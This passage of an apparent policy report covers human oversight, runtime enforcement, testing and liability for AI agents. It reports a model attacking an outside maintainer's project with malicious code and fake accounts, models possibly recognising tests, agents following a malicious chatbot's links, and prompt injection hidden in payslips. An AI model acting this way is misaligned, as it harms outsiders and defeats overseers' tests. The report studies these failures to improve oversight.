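Gardhouse and Oueslati also complain that Article 14 relies on human attention rather than technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automatic logging. This is only partly fair, because the article allows built-in measures and Article 12 separately requires logs. A provider could make the software hold every decision to stop a payment until an official approves it, and count this as an oversight measure. But the Act doesn't specify which actions to hold.

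### The number of reviewers

If an agent takes *a* actions an hour, people review a share *f* of them, and each review lasts *t* seconds, the number of reviewers needed is:

*a* × *f* × *t* / 3,600

Suppose it takes an official 30 seconds to review one of the benefits agent's actions:

| Share reviewed | Reviews per hour | Reviewing time per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600 | Five hours, or five people working without pause |
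| 20% | 120 | One hour, or one person working without pause |
| 2% | 12 | Six minutes |

Five officials could keep up only if the agent worked on several claims at once. On a single claim, each step depends on the result of the last, so the agent would have to wait for every review. With six seconds of work and 30 seconds of waiting per action, it would slow to 100 actions an hour, however many officials were available.

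Reviewing only the riskiest 2% of actions is feasible, but safety then depends on the rule that picks them. If the rule selects 60% of the harmful actions and the reviewer recognizes 90% of those, the office catches 54% of the total. A perfect reviewer would raise this to only 60%, while a rule that selected 90% of the harmful actions would raise it to 81% with the original reviewer.

A selection rate of 60% is not too pessimistic. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, cites a test called WebGuard, in which leading models without special safeguards recognized fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on the web. Newer models may do better, and a fixed rule that selects every decision to stop a payment would not depend on a model's judgement.

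The office can also review a few of the other actions at random to find harmful ones its rule misses. Suppose ten actions an hour are harmful and the rule misses four of them. Reviewing six random actions an hour would take three minutes and have about an 80% chance of catching at least one missed action in a 40-hour week. The rule would have missed 160 harmful actions by then, so random checks help improve the rule but do little to prevent harm in the meantime.

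### Approval in practice

People may also approve with less care as requests pile up, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic says users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If Claude Code asked for approval every two minutes, the average user would make 600 decisions a week.

Many users avoid reviewing each action by turning approval off. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use its agents, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval for everything. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions more than 40% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*.

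Anthropic describes the increase as trust building steadily, but adds that some users may be adjusting the default to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up earlier, so the figures do not prove that experience makes any particular person less cautious.

Blockchain News reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble. That can work for code, which a programmer can often test and restore to an earlier version. It would be riskier at the benefits office, where an interruption may come after the agent has stopped a payment.

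Resilient Cyber also gives an overall approval rate of 93%. Like a low override rate, this may mean that users miss errors or that the agent makes few. A user who rejected 7% of requests at random would have the same approval rate but catch only 7% of the bad requests.

These figures show how much people delegate, but not how well they review, because none of them counts the harmful actions people approved. They also undermine the assumption that a person is checking an agent's work just because the product has an approval feature. An expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

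### Runtime enforcement

Runtime enforcement can check every action as fast as the agent acts. Engineers write a policy as code and place it between the agent and its tools. When the agent requests a tool, the software holds the request, checks it against the policy, and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. It also records the decision.

Koch proposes writing each rule as a set of seven elements, so that engineers and auditors can see exactly what it does. A rule that payments above 1,000 euros need approval might look like this:

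| Element | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The benefits agent |
| Type of action | Start a payment |
| What the rule protects | The city's bank account |
| Condition | The amount is above 1,000 euros |
| Decision | Send to a person |
| Evidence | A record of who approved the payment and when |
| Owner | The head of payments |

This method suits spending limits, as with the refund agent, and limits on data access. The software can let the agent open the file of the family whose claim it is handling and block every other file. It enforces these limits equally strictly on every action throughout the night.

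Koch uses a procurement agent as an example and finds that two requirements are especially easy to enforce this way: ordering only from approved suppliers, and getting a person's approval for purchases above 5,000 euros. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly is hard to enforce, because fairness is too open-ended for a simple check before each action. Koch leaves fairness to the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review of exceptions.

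Intent is also hard to check. A request to change a claimant's bank details looks the same whether it comes from the claimant or from a thief with the claimant's password. The policy can require a second proof of identity, but this does not show what the person intends. Similarly, a rule may correctly allow the agent to stop a payment when a document is 30 days late, even though a caseworker would have found out that the claimant was in hospital.

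A series of permitted actions can also produce a forbidden result. The agent may need to read a claimant's bank statement and write to the landlord. If it mentions the claimant's debts in the letter, it has leaked private information without breaking a rule about either action. To detect this, the software would have to track what the agent has read and check later messages against it.

Some designs use a second language model for cases that fixed rules cannot settle. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026), fixed rules identify forbidden actions, a model assesses ambiguous ones, and high-risk or uncertain cases can go to a person. The paper's example is an agent that drafts replies to customers' emails and then waits for approval.

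In the example's log, a language model decides when to request that approval by reading the agent's records to see whether a draft exists. Ordinary code could have checked for the draft more reliably. A model is more useful for judging whether a draft promises something the company cannot deliver, though text that misleads the agent may also mislead the model checking it.

### What researchers have tested

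Neither paper tests its own proposal. Koch offers a design method, and Cheng and colleagues describe their email agent as an illustration rather than an evaluation. The evidence comes from other studies that Koch cites, with mixed results. In the study where step-by-step checks cut harmful tool calls by an average of 65%, they also improved the completion of harmless tasks by roughly 10%, so safety checks do not always make an agent less useful. In another study, no agent scored above 60% for safety.

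These results do not show how well a complete system of rules, model checks and human reviewers would work at a benefits office. A 65% reduction in harmful calls would still leave 35 of every 100. Koch considers the studies suggestive rather than conclusive, and notes that an action can be unsafe even when there is proof that a check ran.

Companies are already adopting the method. Microsoft, for example, has promoted Agent Control Specification, which IT Brief UK lists among Microsoft's products for testing agents against internal policies and setting controls on them.

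### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

Microsoft also wants to train its models to accept human control. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops itself. The code's single overriding objective is that people keep meaningful control over AI, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026).

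Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above finishing a task. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that a model must never resist correction or shutdown and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. If the benefits agent could not open a tax record, it would have to leave the claim unfinished rather than use another employee's password.

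*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes several other rules that affect agents. A model must stay within its assigned task and make its reasoning visible. Web pages and other outside material cannot change its core rules. Any sub-agents must work under limits at least as strict and also obey shutdown instructions. Users and operators cannot override the code's red lines, which include a ban on helping with cyberattacks.

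Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the July break-in at Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents was "a warning shot". If those agents worked at the benefits agent's pace, reviewing everything they did would take 3,500 people. No company could supervise such a group one action at a time, which is a good argument for models that stay within their limits when nobody is watching.

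The code could help where runtime enforcement is weakest, because a well-trained model may decline a harmful action that no rule covers. But training does not guarantee this. In Anthropic's reruns of a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 often acknowledged that its actions might harm others and carried on anyway. There are no results to judge the code by yet, because Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it opened a six-week consultation. Microsoft planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it to guide development from 2027.

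An agent that stops as soon as an official presses the button can still leave a family with one benefit ended and the next not yet started. The provider has to design the steps so that the agent can stop safely, and the office needs someone to finish the claims left incomplete.

### Evidence that oversight works

The benefits office could test its reviewers by inserting fake harmful actions, which the software would block even if a reviewer approved them. The office would then measure how many harmful actions reviewers caught and how many sound ones they wrongly rejected, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every harmful action.

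To measure approval fatigue, the office could randomly assign officials to review either 12 or 120 actions an hour. If the true detection rate were 90% at the slower pace and 80% at the faster one, the office would need about 200 invented actions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The test should run for several weeks, because attention may fade after the first few days.

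The stop button needs its own test. Engineers could press it at random moments in a copy of the system, count the actions the agent takes after each press, and check for half-finished work. They should repeat the test while sub-agents are running and while the agent is making a payment.

It would be more useful still to compare complete systems, with one group of similar claims going through runtime rules alone and another through the same rules plus human approval for the riskiest actions. If approval prevented few additional harms, the office would do better to have the officials improve the rules and help claimants appeal. If the officials caught many errors that the rules had missed, approval would justify its cost and delay, at least at the volume of requests tested.

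## Can testing show that an agent is safe to deploy?

The frameworks differ on how much proof of safety an organization needs before launching an agent. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment before selling it. Singapore's framework and the Five Eyes guidance also recommend testing first, but they advise organizations to release an agent in stages and monitor its behavior because tests are unlikely to remove all doubt about its safety.

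Suppose a software company sells banks an agent that handles applications for small consumer loans. It reads each application, asks for missing payslips, checks the applicant's credit record, and approves or refuses the loan. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the agent will need a conformity assessment. As with most uses in Annex III, the provider (here, the software company) carries out this assessment itself, so much of the evidence will come from its own tests.

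The two approaches overlap, because the Act also requires monitoring after sale. It lets providers test Annex III systems in real conditions before sale, if the people involved consent and the authorities approve the plan. The approaches differ most when the evidence is incomplete. The software company may not sell the agent under the Act until it can show that the agent complies, whereas under the other two documents a bank could let the agent handle a few applications while it finds out more.

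### What an agent test measures

A chatbot test usually checks whether an answer is right. The loan agent could reach the right decision and still have opened another customer's file on the way. IMDA therefore suggests testing four things, which for this agent might be:

- Task execution: does it make the right decision on the application?
- Policy compliance: does it follow the bank's procedures, such as sending any loan above 5,000 euros to a loan officer?
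- Tool calling: does it use the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order? It should check the credit record before approving a loan, not afterwards.
- Robustness: what does it do when a payslip is unreadable or the credit database is down?

Testers should examine every step an agent takes as well as the result. They should also repeat each test, because an agent may act differently on the same input. Software can check the tool calls, while a person or another model assesses the reasoning. The test environment should be as realistic as possible without letting the agent do harm. Doing both is hard. In 2026, for example, test agents entered real companies' systems.

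IMDA and two other Singapore government bodies worked with Google to test agents that operate a computer screen. One agent helped citizens apply for social assistance. The testers gave it irrelevant personal details, and it included them in the application in a significant number of cases. According to its recorded reasoning, it did this sometimes because the details seemed relevant and sometimes on the assumption that it had to pass on all the information it had. Checking only that the form was complete would not have revealed this problem.

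Another agent tested the safety of chatbots by sending them messages and recording the replies. It worked from screenshots and had trouble copying long texts accurately. When the testers had it talk to a malicious chatbot, it sometimes opened web addresses the chatbot told it to visit. A list of permitted websites would reduce that risk. IMDA's account shows what can go wrong but gives no failure rates.

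In a separate test, the consultancy Knovel Engineering looked for data leaks in an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a property company. The test covered all 28 combinations of seven accounts and four areas of the business. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually steered the conversation towards information those accounts were not allowed to see, such as a hotel's revenue. They compared the agent's answers with those that authorized users received.

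### What 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose the loan agent completes 300 test applications without a failure. As with a clean audit of 300 Dayos tickets, the software company can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 1%. To see why, call that rate *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance of 300 successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

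(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099

If the company's customers handle 10,000 applications a day, a 1% rate still means 100 failures a day. For *n* failure-free runs, the bound is roughly 3/*n*:

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows at 10,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every ten days |

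The true failure rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to show it. To be confident of less than one failure a year, the company would need about 11 million runs without a failure. One failure in the original 300 runs would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

Repeating a few test cases many times gives weaker evidence than running the same number of different cases. If the company ran 30 applications ten times each, and the agent's success depended mainly on the application, the 300 runs would give little more evidence than running each application once. The bound would then be close to 10%.

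### Whether deployment resembles the test

The calculation also assumes that the test applications are a random sample of those the agent will receive. Attackers break this assumption because they look for inputs that work. An applicant who hides instructions in a payslip may try 50 versions, and testing the agent on ordinary payslips would not show whether any of them would succeed.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the results of current evaluations can depend on small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. They say these weaknesses can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They recommend varying the agent's tools, its autonomy and the presence of other agents during testing, and drawing several responses from the model to see the full range of its behaviour. They also warn that agents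 may behave differently when they are being evaluated, which more test cases would not fix.

### The UK study of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected outsiders in nine of 43 runs. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking.

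In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked every time. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

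The model often justified its conduct with poor reasoning. For example, it treated a file written for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such files. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

If this gap between what agents say and what they do also exists in other kinds of work, asking an agent about the rules is a poor test of whether it will follow them. The loan agent might correctly answer that it must not refuse people because of their age, then refuse someone for that reason partway through a long task.

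The study also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Why the figure is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | When it held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | In 89% of runs it stated that its tools' results were fabricated |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | It mainly cited practical obstacles, and often reached the limit on how much text it could process |
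| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | In 24% of runs it stated that its tools' results were fabricated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | It was more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect a test of its conduct |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | The same |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | The same |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | It mainly cited practical obstacles |

A score of zero could mean that a model stayed within the limits, recognized the test or was unable to carry out the attack. Only the first would be a good reason to trust it in deployment. The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test.

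Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. On this view, a failed test is a stronger reason to hold an agent back than a passed test is to release it. Their evidence comes only from cybersecurity exercises and relies heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they make decisions.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

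Developers also use tests to argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines claims about what the company's models can do, how they behave and how well its safeguards would contain them. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

The evaluator METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment, meaning models that do not reliably act as intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"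 and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

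Limited capability is only a temporary reason to think an agent is safe, and it is getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. It still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Limited capability gives a bank little reassurance, however, because even an agent without exceptional ability can refuse a loan to someone who should get one.

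### Behavioural drift

Even a perfect test shows only how an agent behaved when it was tested. Its behaviour can change during use, for example because its memory grows or it adjusts to feedback. This is called behavioural drift. Suppose loan officers often overrule the loan agent when it approves people with seasonal jobs, and the agent stores their corrections. Six months later it might refuse almost everyone with seasonal work, even though nobody has changed the model, the code or the instructions.

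A bank could look for drift by running the same 1,000 past applications through a copy of the agent every month. Two runs on the same day might differ on 10 decisions by chance. If a run three months later differed from the first run on 60, the agent would almost certainly have changed.

Finding the cause is harder. If the bank keeps dated copies of the agent's memory, instructions, tools and model version, an engineer can restore them one at a time to see which one reverses the change. This may be impossible if the agent constantly rewrites its own notes or a supplier replaces the model without notice.

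Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, because a conformity assessment covers a system with documented risks and accuracy. If the agent's behaviour changes and its provider cannot establish how or why, the provider can no longer show that the assessment describes the agent in use.

This conclusion rules out fewer agents than it may seem to. The loan agent could run on a fixed version of the model and start each application without memory of earlier ones. Alternatively, it could keep a memory that staff can inspect, limit and erase. The agents most likely to be ruled out are those that learn freely on the job, an ability some customers may see as an advantage.

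### When an update becomes a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change after sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. With *U* for an unplanned change, *C* for an effect on compliance and *P* for a new purpose:

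Substantial modification = *U* ∧ (*C* ∨ *P*)

The system then needs a new conformity assessment. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that its provider defined and documented in the original assessment do not count. For the loan agent, the test might work out as follows:

| Change | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The software company corrects a spelling mistake in a standard letter | Not substantial, since compliance is unaffected |
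| The agent adjusts to feedback within limits the company tested and documented | Not substantial, since the company planned for it |
| A new model makes the agent less accurate for older applicants, and the company had not planned for the change | Substantial, if the agent may no longer meet the accuracy or data requirements |
| A bank uses the agent to rank job applicants | Substantial, since the purpose is new |

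The difficult cases lie between the second and third rows. A provider could try to avoid new assessments by describing planned changes very broadly, for instance as "improvements based on feedback". That description would cover the agent's refusal of seasonal workers, even though nobody had tested for it. A better plan would set a measurable limit, such as letting feedback move the approval rate for any type of employment by no more than two percentage points before the agent stops learning and a person reviews it.

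According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance by April 2026 on agents whose behaviour changes during use. IMDA's triggers for a change review include new models and tools, changes in the business, falling performance and new legal requirements, whether or not anyone planned the change. This suits drift better, because a drop in performance can start a review before anyone knows the cause. But it leaves companies less certain about when a review is compulsory, which matters more under a law that carries fines.

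### What other safeguards leave for testing to prove

Defenders of gradual release argue that tests do not have to prove as much if other safeguards limit the damage. Permissions are the clearest example. If the bank's payment system rejects any loan above 5,000 euros without an officer's approval, the bank does not have to prove that the agent will never try to pay out more. It only has to check that the payment system rejects the attempt, which is a conventional software test.

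Gradual release also provides evidence from real applications. Suppose a bank starts with 100 applications a day, moves to 1,000 after 30 days and to 10,000 after another 30, and finds no failures along the way:

| Stage | Clean runs beforehand | Failures a day this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 applications a day | 300 in testing | 1 |
| 1,000 a day | 3,000 in use | 1 |
| 10,000 a day | 33,000 in use | About 1 |

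Going straight from the tests to 10,000 applications a day would have allowed 100 failures a day. The gain depends on officers checking every decision and recognizing every failure. Checking 1,000 applications a day at five minutes each would take 83 hours of work each day, or about 11 officers. Some mistakes, such as a loan to someone who stops repaying after a year, take longer than 30 days to appear, and an attacker might wait until the checks end.

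Monitoring and rollback help only with failures that someone notices. IMDA recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each type of alert, from scheduling a review to stopping the agent, and preventing anyone from deleting records of failures. The bank could return to last month's version if the supplier still offers the model it used, but that would not help an applicant who had already lost a flat because the agent wrongly refused the loan for the deposit.

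The first applicants in a gradual release therefore bear a risk that the bank has not yet measured. This is a good reason to require evidence before release for decisions about credit, jobs or benefits, even if the evidence is incomplete. Tests can find obvious failures and confirm that the fixed limits work. A gradual release can then show how often the agent fails in practice.

To check how well tests predict failures, providers could publish the range of failure rates they expect before launch, based on their tests, and independent auditors could check random samples of each agent's decisions for a year afterwards. If the actual rates for 50 agents mostly fell within the predicted ranges, regulators would have good grounds to rely on approval before release. If the rates were often several times higher than predicted, regulators should put more weight on limited permissions and staged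 release.

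## Who is accountable, and must the rules be binding?

Testing and gradual release will not prevent every failure, so somebody has to bear the loss when an agent does harm. Suppose a tax adviser uses an AI agent to pay clients' tax bills from their deposits. The adviser bought the agent from a software firm, which built it on an AI laboratory's model. The agent finds tax offices' bank details through a fourth company's lookup service. One day the service returns an outdated account number. The model does not act on a warning that the account holder's name does not match, and the agent sends 3,000 euros of a client's money to a stranger.

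Any of the four companies could have prevented this. The lookup service could have updated its records, the laboratory could have trained its model to act on such warnings, the software firm could have blocked payments when the names didn't match, and the adviser could have required approval for new accounts.

### What the frameworks expect of each company

| Instrument | AI laboratory | Software firm | Lookup service | Tax adviser |
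|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents the model and its limits | Meets transparency rules if the agent deals with people | No direct duty | Supports its staff's AI literacy |
| NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | Manages its own AI risks | The same, including risks from outside components | Covered only if it provides or uses AI | Assesses the agent and its suppliers |
| Five Eyes guidance | Covered if it helps develop the agent | Separates roles and limits permissions | Others should check its tool | Limits access and sets approval rules |
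| Berkeley profile | Manages risks as a developer | Discloses the agent's autonomy level | Others should limit access to its tool | Writes safeguards into its contracts |
| Singapore's framework | Part of the supply chain, but not the main audience | Agrees on responsibilities with the adviser | The same as the laboratory | Answers for the agent |

The AI Act imposes few requirements here because paying taxes is not a high-risk use. Authorities can fine a company that breaks the Act, but a fine would not return the client's money. The lookup service has the fewest duties, although the failure began with its error. Technical protocols would not help either, since a valid message can contain a wrong account number.

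Even a careful company may be unable to see what the other companies involved are doing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Breeze, a product from the software company HubSpot that lets businesses set up their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the underlying OpenAI model. A customer can also set an agent to start automatically and work without approval.

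### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. In the case of rebranding, the companies can divide the duties differently by contract, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page.

If the tax adviser used its agent to decide which clients were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, it would probably become a provider because it had changed the agent's purpose. It would then need a written agreement with the lookup service covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. The law therefore gives the adviser more help with its suppliers after it adopts a riskier use, although the agent could already send money to the wrong person before then.

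*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) examines how the rules on changed systems would work in practice. The AI Office may publish free model terms for contracts with tool suppliers. Schnurr suggests elsewhere that model terms could make sharing information common practice, but they would be voluntary, so a large supplier could still insist on its own.

A change of purpose can be hard to identify, especially with a general assistant. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company's recruiters rank candidates themselves but ask the assistant to summarize CVs or compare candidates' experience. If this made the company a provider, many ordinary AI users would take on duties meant for developers.

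Schnurr also argues that Article 25 is not well suited to an agent whose own behaviour creates a high-risk purpose. Suppose the tax adviser tells its agent to reduce unpaid fees, and the agent starts refusing instalments to clients with weak bank records, although nobody decided to assess their creditworthiness. A regulator could reply that the adviser chose the goal and granted access to the records, but it is unclear whether that is enough for Article 25 to apply. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes Schnurr's paper, though the views are the author's own.

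It can also be unclear which company is responsible when nobody changes a system's purpose. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set alarm thresholds afterwards. The first vendor improves its scoring with an update it planned in its original assessment. The second system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on, so its alarms may become less reliable. The combined system has become riskier, though neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification.

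Small changes to a model leave a similar gap. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who is responsible for compliance when a developer retrains a model, but not enough to become its provider. If the software firm retrained the laboratory's model on tax letters, the model's documentation could become inaccurate, with no one clearly responsible for correcting it.

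### The revised Product Liability Directive

The client's simplest claim is probably against the adviser, who agreed to pay the tax office and paid somebody else. But the contract may limit the adviser's liability, and a small firm may not have enough money to compensate many clients at once.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim against manufacturers with whom they have no contract. Claimants have to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026.

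The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), treats software as a product whether customers download it or use it online. An AI provider counts as a manufacturer, as does a company that presents a product as its own by putting its name on it. If a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the component's maker or the product's maker. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

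Several of the rules suit agents well:

- A manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and this causes harm.
- An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the attacker exploited a defect. This could cover some prompt injections.
- A list of warnings does not make an unsafe product safe.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. The same presumption applies if the product lacks legally required logging.
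- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI works.

Yet the directive would probably not help the tax adviser's client. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. It does not cover "pure economic loss", which is financial loss that does not result from any of these harms. The client could claim for her family photographs if the agent had destroyed the only copies, but not for the missing 3,000 euros. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability under the directive either, and a company could not use it to claim for a deleted business database.

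A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence. How far the defence protects agent developers will depend on whether courts see a failure such as prompt injection as a known weakness or see each new instance as a new discovery.

The directive works through national laws, and some are late. Law firm Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* reports that Croatia passed its law in June, while Austria and Bulgaria still had only drafts in late November. The old rules still apply to products already on the market. But if an update or an AI system's own learning substantially modifies a product, the directive treats the modified version as newly on the market. An agent sold in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules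 later.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law, but withdrew it in early 2025. Such claims can cover financial losses in some countries, so the directive might have helped the client more than the law that passed.

### What agency law suggests

Courts will have to settle many claims with older legal ideas. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, such as brokers. Kolt uses this law to identify problems with AI agents and suggest rules, but does not apply it to them directly.

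Instructions are always incomplete. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which products it may sell or how it may advertise them. US agency law expects a human agent to interpret instructions reasonably, and sometimes to ask for clarification. Much of the earlier legal literature was about whether software could make a binding contract for its user. The tax payment raises a different contractual problem, because the instruction to pay the bill did not cover what to do about a mismatched name.

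Agency law also normally ties liability to control. Applied naively to AI, this rule would reward the adviser for supervising less, because the claim against the adviser would weaken as the agent acted more freely. Kolt suggests considering who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

That test points strongly to the software firm, because one check in its product would protect the clients of every adviser who uses it. The laboratory may have more money but could not see the payment. The adviser could have required approval, so perhaps the adviser should pay part of the bill too.

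US agency law also makes people liable for carelessly choosing, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule for AI would apply to an adviser who let the AI agent pay any new account without a check. But this liability covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict. The doubt matters less for the tax payment, because anyone who automates payments can foresee that some will go to the wrong account.

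It is also hard to decide how much care to require of AI agents. Human agents with special skills must meet a higher standard, so a specialized AI tax agent might have to as well, even if a general assistant doing the same work would not. Kolt warns that large developers could respond by avoiding specialized products and leaving them to smaller companies with fewer resources to make them safe.

### The case for voluntary frameworks

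Voluntary advice is easier to update than law as technology changes. IMDA revised its framework within four months, while the AI Act's high-risk duties will start more than six years after the European Commission proposed them. A company can also stop following outdated advice, but it must obey an outdated law until legislators change it.

Governments can also use the time to find out which safeguards work, since researchers have tested few of them on complete systems.

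US bank regulators have been even more cautious. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation revised their guidance on the risks of quantitative models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a bank's statistical model for predicting whether borrowers will repay, but not an AI agent that uses the prediction to approve a loan.

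The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the OCC says regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. Regulators can still act when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law, as KPMG (2026) explains. According to a footnote quoted in *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the software vendor Roval AI, banks should use their own risk management to choose controls for tools outside the guidance. The OCC has separately given its examiners a framework for looking at agents.

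The three regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of agents, which fits the argument for learning first. In the meantime, banks have to sort out many of the problems themselves, according to an opinion article in American Banker.

### The case for binding rules

Voluntary rules work best when the company that pays for a safeguard also bears the cost of going without it. Suppose a name check costs the tax adviser 2,000 euros a year and would prevent one 3,000-euro mistake a year. The check is worth having. But if the adviser ends up paying only a share *r* of the loss, it saves money by buying the check only if:

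*r* × 3,000 > 2,000, so *r* > 2/3

If the adviser pays half the loss and clients bear the rest, the check saves the adviser only 1,500 euros a year, so leaving it out is cheaper. Stronger liability would raise *r*, while a binding safety rule could require the check regardless of *r*. The argument is strongest for outsiders, such as the gym member who lost a place on a waiting list to someone else's assistant. They have no contract to rely on and cannot take their business elsewhere.

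Competition adds to the problem, because a company that tests thoroughly may lose customers to one that launches sooner. If neither publishes its test results, buyers cannot tell which product is safer.

The AI Agent Index shows how little companies choose to publish. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025:

| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
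|---|---|
| Refers to a general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Reports results on tests of ability | 9 |
| Reports internal safety results | 5 |
| Has a safety document about the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Documents testing by outsiders | 3 |

The Index looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, or 240 items in all, and found nothing public for 135 of them. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information on one. The team gave developers four weeks to correct its findings, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

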